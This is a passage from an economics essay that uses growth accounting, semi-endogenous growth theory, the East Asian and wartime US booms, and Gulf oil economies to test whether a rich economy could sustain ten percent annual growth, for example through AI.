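| Singapore | 20% (1965) to 61% (1990) | 11% (1960) to 47% (1984) | 7.9% (1968–80) | 4.2% |
| South Korea | 11% (1965) to 38% (1990) | about 5% (early 1950s) to nearly 40% (1991) | 6.3% (1962–82), then 8.4% (1982–91) | 4.4% |
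| Taiwan | 14% (1965) to 43% (1990) | about 10% (early 1950s) to 27% (1975) | 6.8% (1962–94) | 3.5% |
| China | 5% (1977) to 20% (2007) | 37% (2014) | 7.6% (1977–91), then 8.6% (1991–2010) | Not in the data |

Population growth brought total growth close to 10 percent in several of these booms and above it in Japan. Under the convergence equation, growth in South Korea and China would not have accelerated mid-boom unless their policies had changed. China's two income figures come from different datasets, so the comparison over time is only approximate.

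Growth per head slowed to between 3 and 4.5 percent a year in Japan, Singapore and Taiwan, and in South Korea after 1991. That is still fast for a middle- or high-income country. All four kept catching up, Japan at less than half its former speed and the others at half to two-thirds of theirs.

### West Germany and Italy

West Germany and Italy started closer to the US income level, and they grew more slowly. West Germany's economy grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1950s, while it was still rebuilding. On Maddison's estimates, income per head in both countries rose by about 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. It rose from less than half of the US level to more than three-quarters in West Germany, and from over a third to just under two-thirds in Italy.

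As in Japan, rebuilding and catching up overlapped. Bombing had destroyed factories and railways but left most of the workforce and its skills intact. When these countries rebuilt, they could also adopt production methods that American firms had developed while Europe was in depression and at war. The two processes are hard to separate because a new plant on a bombed site both replaced lost capacity and introduced newer technology.

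Policy Exchange's *Economic Transformation* (2024) compared eight countries' transformations and noted that most of the countries were quite unlike present-day Britain. France and Germany were rebuilding after a war, while Ireland, Poland, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore started far behind the leading economies. The eighth was Britain under Margaret Thatcher, which improved much less.

### Capital and labour, or productivity?

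Young used growth accounting, which splits output growth into the parts due to capital, labour and productivity, and found that most of East Asia's growth came from using far more capital and labour. Many economists in the early 1990s had thought the region's success must reflect exceptional productivity growth. The table shows his estimates of each input's growth multiplied by that input's share of income. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out agriculture.

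| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5% | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.6% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

(Young's rates are logarithmic, which makes them slightly lower than compound rates. South Korea's 10.4 percent is equivalent to compound growth of 11.0 percent.)

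TFP growth of around 2 percent is respectable but not exceptional. Young points out that some countries in Latin America and the OECD did as well over equally long periods. East Asia stood out for how quickly it put people and capital to work. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990. That rise alone added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth per head. The share of Singapore's workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16 to 66 percent.

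Most of these changes can't happen twice. If the share of Singaporeans in work nearly doubled again, almost everyone would be working, including children and pensioners. Singapore's capital stock also grew 3 percentage points a year faster than its output, so by 1990 the country used about twice as much capital per unit of output as in 1966. Growth in output per worker, adjusted for skills and hours, fell from 9.2 percent a year in the late 1960s to 2.7 percent in the 1970s and 0.2 percent in the 1980s.

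Young's estimates are less certain than they look. He had to estimate Singapore's construction in the 1950s partly from its cement imports. At least 40 percent of the industrial output in Singapore's production index had no adjustment for price changes. Taiwan's statisticians assumed that civil servants became more productive every year, and dropping that assumption reduces Taiwan's TFP growth from 2.4 to 1.9 percent. The capital share matters even more. Young put Singapore's at 53 percent, which is high by international standards. With a share of one third, the same data would give TFP growth of about 0.9 percent a year instead of −0.3 percent.

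Growth accounting can understate how much technology mattered. When a Korean mill bought a modern foreign loom, it got new capital and new technology in the same purchase, and growth accounting credits much of the gain to capital. Yet the mill might not have invested at all if only old looms had been available. Young's results show that East Asia had to invest heavily to use foreign technology, but not that it could have kept investing profitably without that technology.

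Eichengreen and colleagues found that in their sample of fast-growing countries, TFP growth fell from 3.04 percent a year before a slowdown to 0.09 percent after it, which accounts for 85 percent of the drop in growth. Part of the apparent conflict with Young's findings comes from different definitions. Eichengreen and colleagues measured labour by the number of people aged 15 to 64, so growth from putting more of those people to work counts as TFP. Their TFP figures also include growth from moving workers off farms. Young counted the extra workers as labour and left farming out of his figures for South Korea and Taiwan.

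The two accounts agree that much of the growth came from changes with a natural limit, whichever heading they go under.

### The income at which growth slows

Eichengreen and colleagues also tried to find the income at which fast growth ends. They counted a slowdown if three conditions held:

1. Income per head had grown by at least 3.5 percent a year for seven years.
2. Growth over the following seven years was at least 2 percentage points lower.
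3. Income per head was above $10,000 in 2005 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

Among countries that slowed down, excluding oil exporters, average growth fell from 5.6 to 2.1 percent a year, at an average income of $16,740. A slowdown was most likely when a country reached 58 percent of the leading country's income. By the earlier arithmetic, a country at that point growing at 10 percent a year would need about seven more years to catch up with the leader.

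Countries vary a lot around these averages. Hong Kong and Singapore slowed at much higher incomes than most, perhaps because they were so open to trade. The method also identifies a slowdown in the United States in 1968, which can't have been caused by running out of foreign technology to copy. Many of the European slowdowns date from the early 1970s, so the oil crisis and other events that hit many countries at once may explain some of what looks like an effect of income.

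The estimated threshold also changed when the data were revised. Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2013), in *Growth Slowdowns Redux*, repeated the analysis with revised statistics and found two clusters of slowdowns, at $10,000–11,000 and at $15,000–16,000. South Korea's main slowdown moved from 1997, at an income of $17,843, to 1989, at $10,570. The risk of a slowdown now peaked when a country's income was about three-quarters of the leading country's, instead of 58 percent. Several countries had slowed twice, so there may be no single point at which catch-up growth ends.

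Pritchett and Summers think a country's chance of a slowdown depends much more on how fast it is growing than on its level of income. They estimate that a country with China's 2011 income and average growth had a 4.5 percent chance of a slowdown, rising to 5.7 percent at an income of $20,000. At China's actual growth rate, the chances were 14.4 percent and 15.7 percent. Barro likewise calls it a myth that countries tend to get stuck partway to being rich, in a "middle-income trap".

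In their first paper, Eichengreen and colleagues calculated that China would reach their dollar threshold around 2015 to 2017 and 58 percent of US income in the early 2020s if its growth continued. They also identified other warning signs, including an undervalued currency, low consumption and the speed of growth itself. China slowed sooner than the thresholds implied. Its growth fell from more than 10 percent in 2010, when income per head was only $7,129 on the revised data, to less than 8 percent in 2012. By 2024 the official rate was about 5 percent. China slowed while it still had much left to copy, as Pritchett and Summers would have expected.

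Barro's equation underestimated China's growth in the short run. It projected growth of 3.5 percent a year per head from 2015, but officially reported growth in total output stayed at about 6 percent or more until 2019. Being far from the frontier makes fast growth possible, but neither the equation nor the thresholds can predict with much precision when it will stop.

### What the booms show about building quickly

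These cases can also be read more optimistically, because the economies did manage to build what rapid growth required. Between 1966 and 1990, capital input grew by between 11 and 14 percent a year in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, on Young's figures. South Korea's output outside agriculture rose about twelvefold in those 24 years, and its manufacturing output almost thirtyfold. The share of its non-military workforce with at least some secondary schooling rose from 27 to 75 percent. Construction firms, schools, banks and government offices all had to expand faster than many people would have thought manageable.

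Young's findings strengthen the argument that factories, skills and institutions can expand at ten percent a year. If most of the growth came from extra capital and labour, ordinary investment and training can produce ten percent growth for decades without unusually rapid productivity gains, as long as there are worthwhile investments to make and enough people to train.

The East Asian economies had advantages that a frontier economy would lack. They could buy machines from countries that had already worked out how to make them, and sell their goods in much larger and richer markets. Japan's exports grew by 17.1 percent a year in dollar terms from 1951 to 1965, while US exports grew by 4.7 percent. If the United States or the rich world as a whole grew at 10 percent, its suppliers and customers would have to expand too, and most of them would be inside that same economy. The East Asian economies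 also had large reserves of farm workers and of adults who had not yet taken paid jobs.

The catch-up arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much new technology a rich country would need to be in a similar position. For income per head to grow at 10 percent for eight years, with ordinary progress continuing at 2 percent, the technology available at the start would have to support about 1.8 times the country's current income. For 25 years of such growth, it would have to support 6.6 times as much. Japan in 1955 could learn from an economy with about four times its income per head, and could send engineers to see how it worked. If AI produced a comparable backlog of inventions, no country would yet have shown how to run an economy with them, and firms would have to discover the faults themselves.

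## How fast the richest economies have grown, and what ten percent would require

GDP per head in the United States, the frontier economy since about 1900, has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) puts GDP per head at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 prices.

| Period | Growth in US GDP per head, per year |
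|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

Growth rates in the fastest and slowest of these periods differ by less than one percentage point. Even the Great Depression made little difference in the long run. GDP per head fell by nearly 20 percent in four years but was passing its previous peak by 1939.

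Output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6 percent afterwards, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Productivity growth has recovered somewhat in the 2020s. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts it at about 2 percent a year outside farming over the previous five years, and attributes part of the improvement in the technology sector to AI. The bank still expects the US economy's potential growth to average only 2.1 percent a year from 2025 to 2029.

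### The best decades

Leaving aside the war years, the best American decade on record ran from mid-1958 to mid-1968, when total GDP grew by 5.0 percent a year. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, calculated this after the presidential candidate Tim Pawlenty proposed 5 percent growth as a national target. It found no other postwar decade that reached 5 percent, and none since the early 1970s that reached even 4 percent. The record decade had a favourable starting point because the economy was just coming out of a recession.

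Part of that growth came from a rising population. *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* (Benjamin Jones and Olken, 2007) reports that growth per head averaged 3.3 percent a year in the best decade and 1.0 percent in the worst. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year, total growth of 10 percent would mean about 9.5 percent per head, almost three times the rate in the best decade.

Jones and Olken compared the best and worst decades of 125 countries. Nearly all had a decade much better than America's best and another much worse than its worst. Only the very richest countries avoided both extremes. Kenworthy (2022), in *Economic growth*, finds that growth in many rich democracies has been steady enough since 1870 for a single rate to fit the record. The exceptions include Japan, Italy, Spain and Ireland, which grew faster while catching up after the Second World War than they had before it.

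### Britain's record

Britain led the world economy before the United States did, and it grew more slowly. Broadberry (2022) calculates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that Britain's GDP per head rose by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, income per head little more than doubled in 170 years, a period that includes the whole Industrial Revolution. Broadberry argues that Britain pulled ahead more because its economy rarely shrank than because it grew quickly.

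Britain's fastest productivity growth as a leading economy came in 1856–73, when output per hour rose by 2.06 percent a year. Growth then slowed to 1.18 percent in 1873–99 and 0.84 percent in 1899–1913, according to *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). Growth reached 3.74 percent in 1950–73, but by then Britain was behind the United States and could borrow American methods.

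For a long time, new technology affected only a small part of the British economy. Crafts estimates that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

A frontier economy needs new ideas to keep growing, and producing them has taken more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more by splitting growth into two factors:

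growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at the same rate forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year. Had it stayed constant, the extra researchers would have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

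Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments for cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the companies in a large sample.

These cases could be misleading if growth comes mainly from opening new fields. Work on steam engines may run into diminishing returns, but then someone invents the electric motor. To check, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, where the invention of new fields should show up in total factor productivity (TFP). They measured research output by TFP growth. For the input, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

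Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of that fall reflects the 23-fold increase in research, which did not raise growth. The rest, a factor of less than two, reflects a decline in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). The measure leaves out foreign research, and TFP can change for reasons unrelated to invention, but neither problem is likely to account for a gap that large.

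A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder" in the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" After 25 doublings, a chip holds about 32 million times as many transistors as it did at the start. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original number, so unsurprisingly it takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their measure is still the relevant one for the debate about ten percent growth, because growth at any constant percentage is exponential.

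### Why growth depends on more and more research

If ideas keep getting harder to find, research effort has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. Semi-endogenous growth theory builds on this point. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a simple version, in which the stock of ideas, *A*, grows at the rate

*g*<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

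*R* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. If β is above zero and *R* stays fixed, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. Steady growth requires *R*<sup>λ</sup> to rise as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>.

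Ideas differ from machines in that any number of people can use the same one at once. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once. Income per head therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and in the long run it grows in proportion to research effort:

growth in income per head = γ × growth in research effort

The constant γ, which Jones sets to one third, combines λ, β and the importance of ideas in production. Since the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 percent, research effort must eventually grow at the same rate as the population. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because research drives growth, but the long-run pace is set by population growth, which the theory takes as given.

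If γ is one third, ten percent annual growth in income per head from ideas alone would require research effort to grow by 33 percent a year (1.10<sup>3</sup> = 1.331), doubling every 2.4 years. Jones reports that the number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018.

A single large increase in research effort would not sustain ten percent growth. Suppose research effort jumped tenfold overnight and then grew by 3 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, roughly the values that fit the US data, growth from ideas would rise from 1 percent a year to 10 percent. But it would fall halfway back to 1 percent in a little over three years and average only 5.6 percent over the first eight years.

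This result is very sensitive to β. For computer chips, Jones puts β at only 0.2. If that value applied to the whole economy and long-run growth from ideas were still 1 percent, growth would take 48 years to fall halfway back.

### Where America's two percent came from

In this theory, only population growth can keep raising living standards forever. Yet Jones estimates that population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in US output per person since the 1950s.

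| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Better use of workers and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. Women entered paid work in large numbers. Falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the work they were best at. This change is the main evidence behind the figure for better use of workers and resources.

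Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says the contribution from better use of workers and resources is very uncertain. The split between a larger research share and population growth also depends on his choice of one third for γ.

All the sources except population growth have a limit. Years of schooling cannot rise forever, and American educational attainment has been levelling off since the 1990s. If the other sources ran out and population kept growing by 1 percent a year, growth in income per head would fall to about 0.3 percent a year. Much of America's growth has therefore come from one-time changes, as Singapore's did, but over a much longer period.

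The research workforce could still grow. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as full-time researchers, and women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones suggests that the number of researchers could rise by a factor of three to seven as China, India and other countries develop, which might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention might add as much as 0.3 points. Together, these gains would be well under one percentage point a year, which might offset a slowdown but would not bring growth anywhere near ten percent.

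On this account, the steady 2 percent is partly a coincidence, because several temporary sources of growth added up to roughly the same total for decades. That makes the rate less reliable as a forecast, and the theory predicts a slowdown unless some new source of growth appears.

### How fast productivity would have to grow

Growth accounting shows how much of a ten percent growth rate would have to come from productivity. The standard formula, which Crafts uses for Britain, is:

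*g*<sub>Y</sub> = α*g*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − α)*g*<sub>L</sub> + *g*<sub>TFP</sub>

Here *g*<sub>Y</sub>, *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is the capital share. A capital share of 0.4 is close to the current American figure: Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts his simulations at 38.2 percent. Suppose that capital grows as fast as output, at 10 percent a year, and labour grows at 0.5 percent. Then:

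*g*<sub>TFP</sub> = 10 − (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 0.5) = 5.7 percent a year

Automation could raise the capital share by moving work from people to machines. With a share of 0.55, the growing capital stock would contribute more and the requirement would fall:

*g*<sub>TFP</sub> = 10 − (0.55 × 10) − (0.45 × 0.5) = 4.3 percent a year

American TFP has grown by roughly 1 percent a year over the last half-century. Even in the boom of 1948–73, it grew by about 1.9 percent a year, if Jones's 2016 figures are converted to this formula using a capital share of 0.4. Ten percent growth would require TFP to grow more than twice as fast as in that boom with the higher capital share, and three times as fast with the lower one. TFP would also have to grow faster than in the booms that Eichengreen and colleagues studied, where it rose by about 3 percent a year before the slowdown in countries that had the advantage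 of copying from richer ones.

More workers could not easily make up the difference. If TFP growth stayed at 1 percent and capital grew by 10 percent, labour would have to grow by 8.3 percent a year, doubling the workforce in less than nine years. Goldman Sachs expects labour force growth to add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual US growth over the next few years.

Growth accounting attributes to capital some growth that better technology made possible, as it does for the East Asian booms. In the long run, capital tends to grow in line with output, so a rise in TFP also leads to more investment. Output per worker then grows at *g*<sub>TFP</sub> / (1 − α). With a capital share (α) of 0.4, TFP growth of 5.7 percent raises output per worker by 9.5 percent a year, and workforce growth of 0.5 percent brings total growth to 10 percent. At the actual TFP growth rate of about 1 percent, the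 same formula gives 1.7 percent per worker, not far from the American record.

### How much the country would have to invest

For capital to grow by 10 percent a year, a country has to add that much to its stock of buildings, machines and software as well as replacing whatever wears out. The share of GDP it has to invest is:

investment share = (capital ÷ GDP) × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

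Jones puts US capital, including housing and public infrastructure, at about three times GDP. If 5 percent of it wears out each year, growth of 2 percent requires investment of 3 × (2 + 5) = 21 percent of GDP. Growth of 10 percent requires 3 × (10 + 5) = 45 percent.

The United States invests a little over a fifth of its GDP, about what the formula gives for 2 percent growth. China invests around two fifths. A 45 percent share would exceed China's in recent years and roughly match Singapore's at its peak in 1984. Such a share is possible, but no large rich economy has invested that much.

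The cost to households would be large at first. Raising investment from 21 to 45 percent of GDP would cut the share left for everything else from 79 to 55 percent, a fall of 30 percent. If output grew by 10 percent a year from the start, spending on everything else would regain its old level in about four years. After about five years, it would be higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. A single country could soften the initial fall by borrowing from abroad, but the rich world as a whole would have far fewer lenders.

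The requirement depends on what kind of capital the economy needs:

| Assumptions | Investment at 2% growth | Investment at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital three times GDP, 5% depreciation | 21% of GDP | 45% of GDP |
| Capital twice GDP, 5% depreciation | 14% of GDP | 30% of GDP |
| Capital three times GDP, 10% depreciation | 36% of GDP | 60% of GDP |

The second row roughly fits the American capital stock without housing, which might not have to grow by 10 percent a year. The third shows what would happen if more of the stock wore out or became obsolete quickly, as computer chips do.

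Cheaper machines would also help. The price of equipment relative to other goods and services has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1960, according to Jones, while Americans still spend about the same share of GDP on it. If AI made machines even cheaper, a country could expand its capital by 10 percent a year while spending less than 45 percent of GDP.

Investment can't replace productivity growth, though. If TFP kept growing at 1 percent and labour at 0.5 percent, capital would have to grow by almost 22 percent a year to produce ten percent growth. That would take investment of 80 percent of GDP in the first year and more later, because capital would be growing faster than output. If investment stayed at 21 percent of GDP, TFP would have to grow by 8.9 percent in the first year.

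### What the steady record says about AI

The American record is strong evidence against the simple argument that AI must bring ten percent growth because it is such an important invention. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers were enormously important too. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth over that period stayed near 2 percent a year or fell below it.

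Major inventions have still produced temporary accelerations in growth (Syverson 2026). During the computer and internet boom, growth in US output per hour rose from 1.6 percent a year in 1990–95 to 3.0 percent in 1995–2000, according to Jones (2016). It was still 2.7 percent in 2000–07, then fell to 1.7 percent. To reach ten percent growth, AI would have to raise the growth rate by more than five times as much as that boom did, and the increase would have to last.

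These accelerations are small partly because new technology spreads slowly. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, noted that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s and did not finish until the 1940s. An invention that doubles output over 50 years adds 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, while one that doubles it over 10 years adds 7.2 points. The historical record is therefore a good guide to AI-driven growth only if AI spreads about as fast as earlier inventions did.

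Alternatively, these inventions may have made a large difference that doesn't show up in the growth rate. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) suggested that an economy with only steam or only electricity would soon have run into diminishing returns, and that each great invention kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep growth at 2 percent for another 50 years. The data can't settle this, because nobody knows how fast the United States would have grown without electricity.

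Automation is also not new. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated in which years, a step the paper calls "heroic". If it is even roughly right, decades of extensive automation coincided with growth of about 2 percent.

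But every year in the American and British records comes from an economy that still needed people for the tasks machines couldn't do, including most research. Semi-endogenous theory attributes slow growth at the frontier to slow growth in research effort, which has so far depended on how many people societies could train and employ as researchers. If machines could do all the research, research effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing power, and the theory would no longer predict 2 percent growth. Jones told his San Francisco audience that a career spent studying the steady 2 percent line would naturally bias him towards pessimism about AI and growth. He still expects AI to change the economy profoundly, but over the next 25 years rather than the next five.

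## Rich economies that recorded growth near or above ten percent

A few rich economies have recorded growth of about ten percent or more, and each is a possible counterexample to the claim that no mature economy has sustained it. Four tests help to sort them:

- **Duration:** growth averages ten percent for at least eight years.
- **Breadth:** most of the economy grows quickly, and not just one industry.
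- **Size:** the economy is too large for one oilfield or company to dominate. Ten million people is a reasonable minimum.
- **New ground:** output rises well above its previous peak.

### The United States in the Second World War

The hardest case for the historical objection is the United States in the early 1940s, when the frontier economy itself grew by more than ten percent a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, gives these growth rates for real GDP, as reproduced in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* (2025):

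| 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 8.8% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 7.9% | −1.0% | −11.6% | −1.1% |

US real GDP grew by an average of 14.0 percent a year from 1939 to 1944, based on the output levels in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025). The population was growing by a little over 1 percent a year, so output per head grew by almost 13 percent a year.

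The United States has passed Werker's eight-year test only once since 1929, with growth of 10.4 percent a year from 1935 to 1943. His list omits this period because his data start in 1960. But the period began during the Great Depression, when output was still 11 percent below its 1929 level, and ended near the height of the war effort. Growth averaged 3.5 percent a year between 1929 and 1948, which were both peacetime years with low unemployment.

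The wartime level of output did not last either. GDP fell by 13.5 percent between 1944 and 1947 and did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

### Where the wartime output came from

Much of the growth came from more people working for longer. Higgs (1992) reports in *Wartime Prosperity?* that the official unemployment rate fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944. Over the same period, the armed forces grew by almost 11 million people, more than the fall in the number of unemployed, so employers had to find new workers as well as hire the unemployed. Teenagers left school, women who had worked at home took paid jobs, and older people came out of retirement.

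The share of people aged 14 and over in civilian work rose from 47.6 to 57.9 percent between 1940 and 1944, and the average week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 to 45.2 hours. If hours rose by the same proportion in other industries, the two changes together raised civilian hours worked per person by 44 percent. With labour receiving 70 percent of national income, that increase would account for a little under half of the growth in output over those four years. The calculation leaves out the extra soldiers, whose pay also counts towards GDP.

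The government also financed two-thirds of all investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945. Private companies ran many of the new plants while the government kept ownership. Braun and McGrattan (1993), in *The Macroeconomics of War and Peace*, list $3.8 billion for aircraft plants, $1.3 billion for steel and about $700 million each for aluminium and synthetic rubber. By late 1944 the government owned 90 percent of the country's capacity to make magnesium, a light metal used in aircraft. Existing factories also produced more by running more night shifts.

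Most of these sources of growth were nearly exhausted before the war ended. By 1944 hardly anyone was unemployed, and GDP growth had fallen to less than half its 1943 rate. If civilian employment and manufacturing hours had risen again by the same proportions, 70 percent of people over 13 would have been in civilian work and the manufacturing week would have reached 54 hours.

The episode still shows that a frontier economy, with little technology left to copy, can grow ten percent a year for a few years if it suddenly has much more labour and capital to use. People who expect AI to do the work of extra staff are in effect predicting another surge in labour, but one that would not be limited by the country's population.

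### What wartime GDP measured

The 14 percent figure depends heavily on the prices statisticians assign to weapons. In peacetime, they can add up cars and haircuts using market prices, which reflect what buyers are willing to pay. During the war, the government was the only buyer of bombers, and it controlled most other prices too. Higgs argues that the United States had a command economy by 1943, so its GDP can't be compared directly with GDP before or after the war.

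Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, produced much lower estimates. In his revised series, he allowed for the overpricing of some war goods and left out soldiers' pay and upkeep. He also calculated output on a "peacetime concept", which counted government spending only if it provided goods for consumers or added to the stock of capital, including durable military equipment. Higgs went further and removed all military spending. Growth from 1939 to 1944 looks very different from one measure to the next:

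| Measure of output | Growth per year, 1939–44 |
|---|---|
| Current BEA series | 14.0% |
| Commerce Department series from 1975 | 11.5% |
| Kuznets's revised series | 6.3% |
| Kuznets's peacetime concept | 4.1% |
| Higgs's series without military spending | 1.1% |

(The first row shows GDP. The others show gross national product, a similar measure that includes residents' income from abroad.)

The lower and higher figures measure different things. Leaving out tanks makes sense when measuring whether Americans became better off, but a measure of how fast an economy can expand production should include them, because a tank uses steel, labour and machine time whatever its value to consumers. Kuznets himself thought it right to count war output during a struggle for national survival, and did not adopt the peacetime concept for the war years.

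Higgs argues that GDP cannot measure even wartime production, because without market prices there is no meaningful way to add a bomber to a bushel of wheat. His objection is reasonable for the growth rate, which could be several percentage points too high. But physical output was enormous. Between mid-1940 and mid-1945, American factories made 297,000 aircraft, 86,338 tanks and 6,500 naval ships, as well as landing craft.

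Households did not share in the boom. Official figures show consumption per head roughly unchanged between 1941 and 1944, but Higgs argues that they understate inflation, because price controls led to black markets and worse goods. Using a price index by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, he finds that consumption per head fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943. It rose by 18 percent in 1946. These figures leave out some of the hardship, since Americans couldn't buy new cars, spent hours queuing and often moved into crowded housing near war plants. Private investment also fell, by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943.

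The same price controls exaggerate the slump after the war. When the controls ended, the official price index recorded some wartime inflation as if it had just happened, which made output in 1946 look too low compared with 1944. Kuznets's revised series shows output rising by 8 percent in 1946, while the BEA's GDP figure falls by 11.6 percent.

At its peak, the American effort in the Second World War absorbed about 40 percent of national output, close to the 45 percent of GDP that the United States might have to invest to keep its capital growing at ten percent a year. The war shows that a rich country can redirect that much output within a few years, but the United States did so by drafting 10 million people, rationing petrol and stopping production of family cars.

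### Whether the factories became more productive

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or by about a tenth in total. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4 percent a year. Many economists have assumed instead that the war made American industry more efficient, because workers learned quickly when they built the same ship or aircraft hundreds of times.

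Field attributes the decline to the sudden switch to unfamiliar products and to shortages, which interrupted production and led firms to hoard materials. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he adds that most of the learning was specific to products such as bombers, which the country soon stopped making. Manufacturing TFP had risen by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, so in his view the war interrupted strong progress.

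Braun and McGrattan estimated productivity for the economy as a whole, leaving out government pay, and found nothing unusual. They calculated TFP growth between 1941 and 1944 in three steps:

1. Counting only privately owned capital, TFP grew by 4.3 percent a year, which looks like a burst of innovation.
2. Including government-owned factories run by private firms reduced this to 2.5 percent, because some of the extra output came from plants that the first calculation had missed.
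3. Adjusting for longer hours, which kept machines running for more of the week, reduced it to 1.8 percent. The normal peacetime rate was about 2 percent.

The two studies differ partly because manufacturing was disrupted much more than farming, transport or shops. They also use different prices. When an aircraft factory switched from the B-24 bomber to the B-29, which cost about three times as much, statisticians had to decide how much of the extra cost reflected a better aircraft and how much was inflation. Officials at the time lacked the data to do this, so they assumed that munitions prices were flat.

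Field instead adjusted the value of manufacturing output using consumer goods prices. But Higgs considers it well established that munitions prices rose much less than civilian prices. If so, Field's method understates munitions output. Munitions made up roughly 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944, so if their output was a quarter higher than his method implies, total manufacturing output was about 10 percent higher, and the fall in TFP shrinks from 3.7 percent a year to around half a percent. Field says his estimates for individual war years are less certain than those for 1941 to 1948, because munitions did not dominate manufacturing in either 1941 or 1948.

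With ordinary growth in the workforce, TFP would have to rise by 4.3 to 5.7 percent a year to produce ten percent growth. The two studies disagree about TFP growth, but neither estimate comes close to that range once it includes the government's factories, so the boom relied overwhelmingly on extra labour and capital.

### Oil, gas and casinos

The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Macao, the three economies on Werker's list that started out rich, sustained their rapid growth, but it was not broad-based and their economies were small.

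In the Emirates, annual oil production rose from 253 million barrels in 1970 to 619 million in 1975, according to Werker. Oil revenue rose much faster, from $233 million to $6 billion, because prices went up and the government took a larger share.

The Emirates had only a little over half a million people in 1975, so they produced more than 1,000 barrels of oil per person that year. To match that today, the United States would have to produce about ten times as much oil as the whole world does.

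Immigration also explains much of the growth. The populations of the Emirates and Qatar more than doubled during their booms as foreign workers arrived. A population that doubles in eight or nine years grows by 8 to 9 percent a year. At that pace, ten percent growth in total output raises output per head by only 1 or 2 percent.

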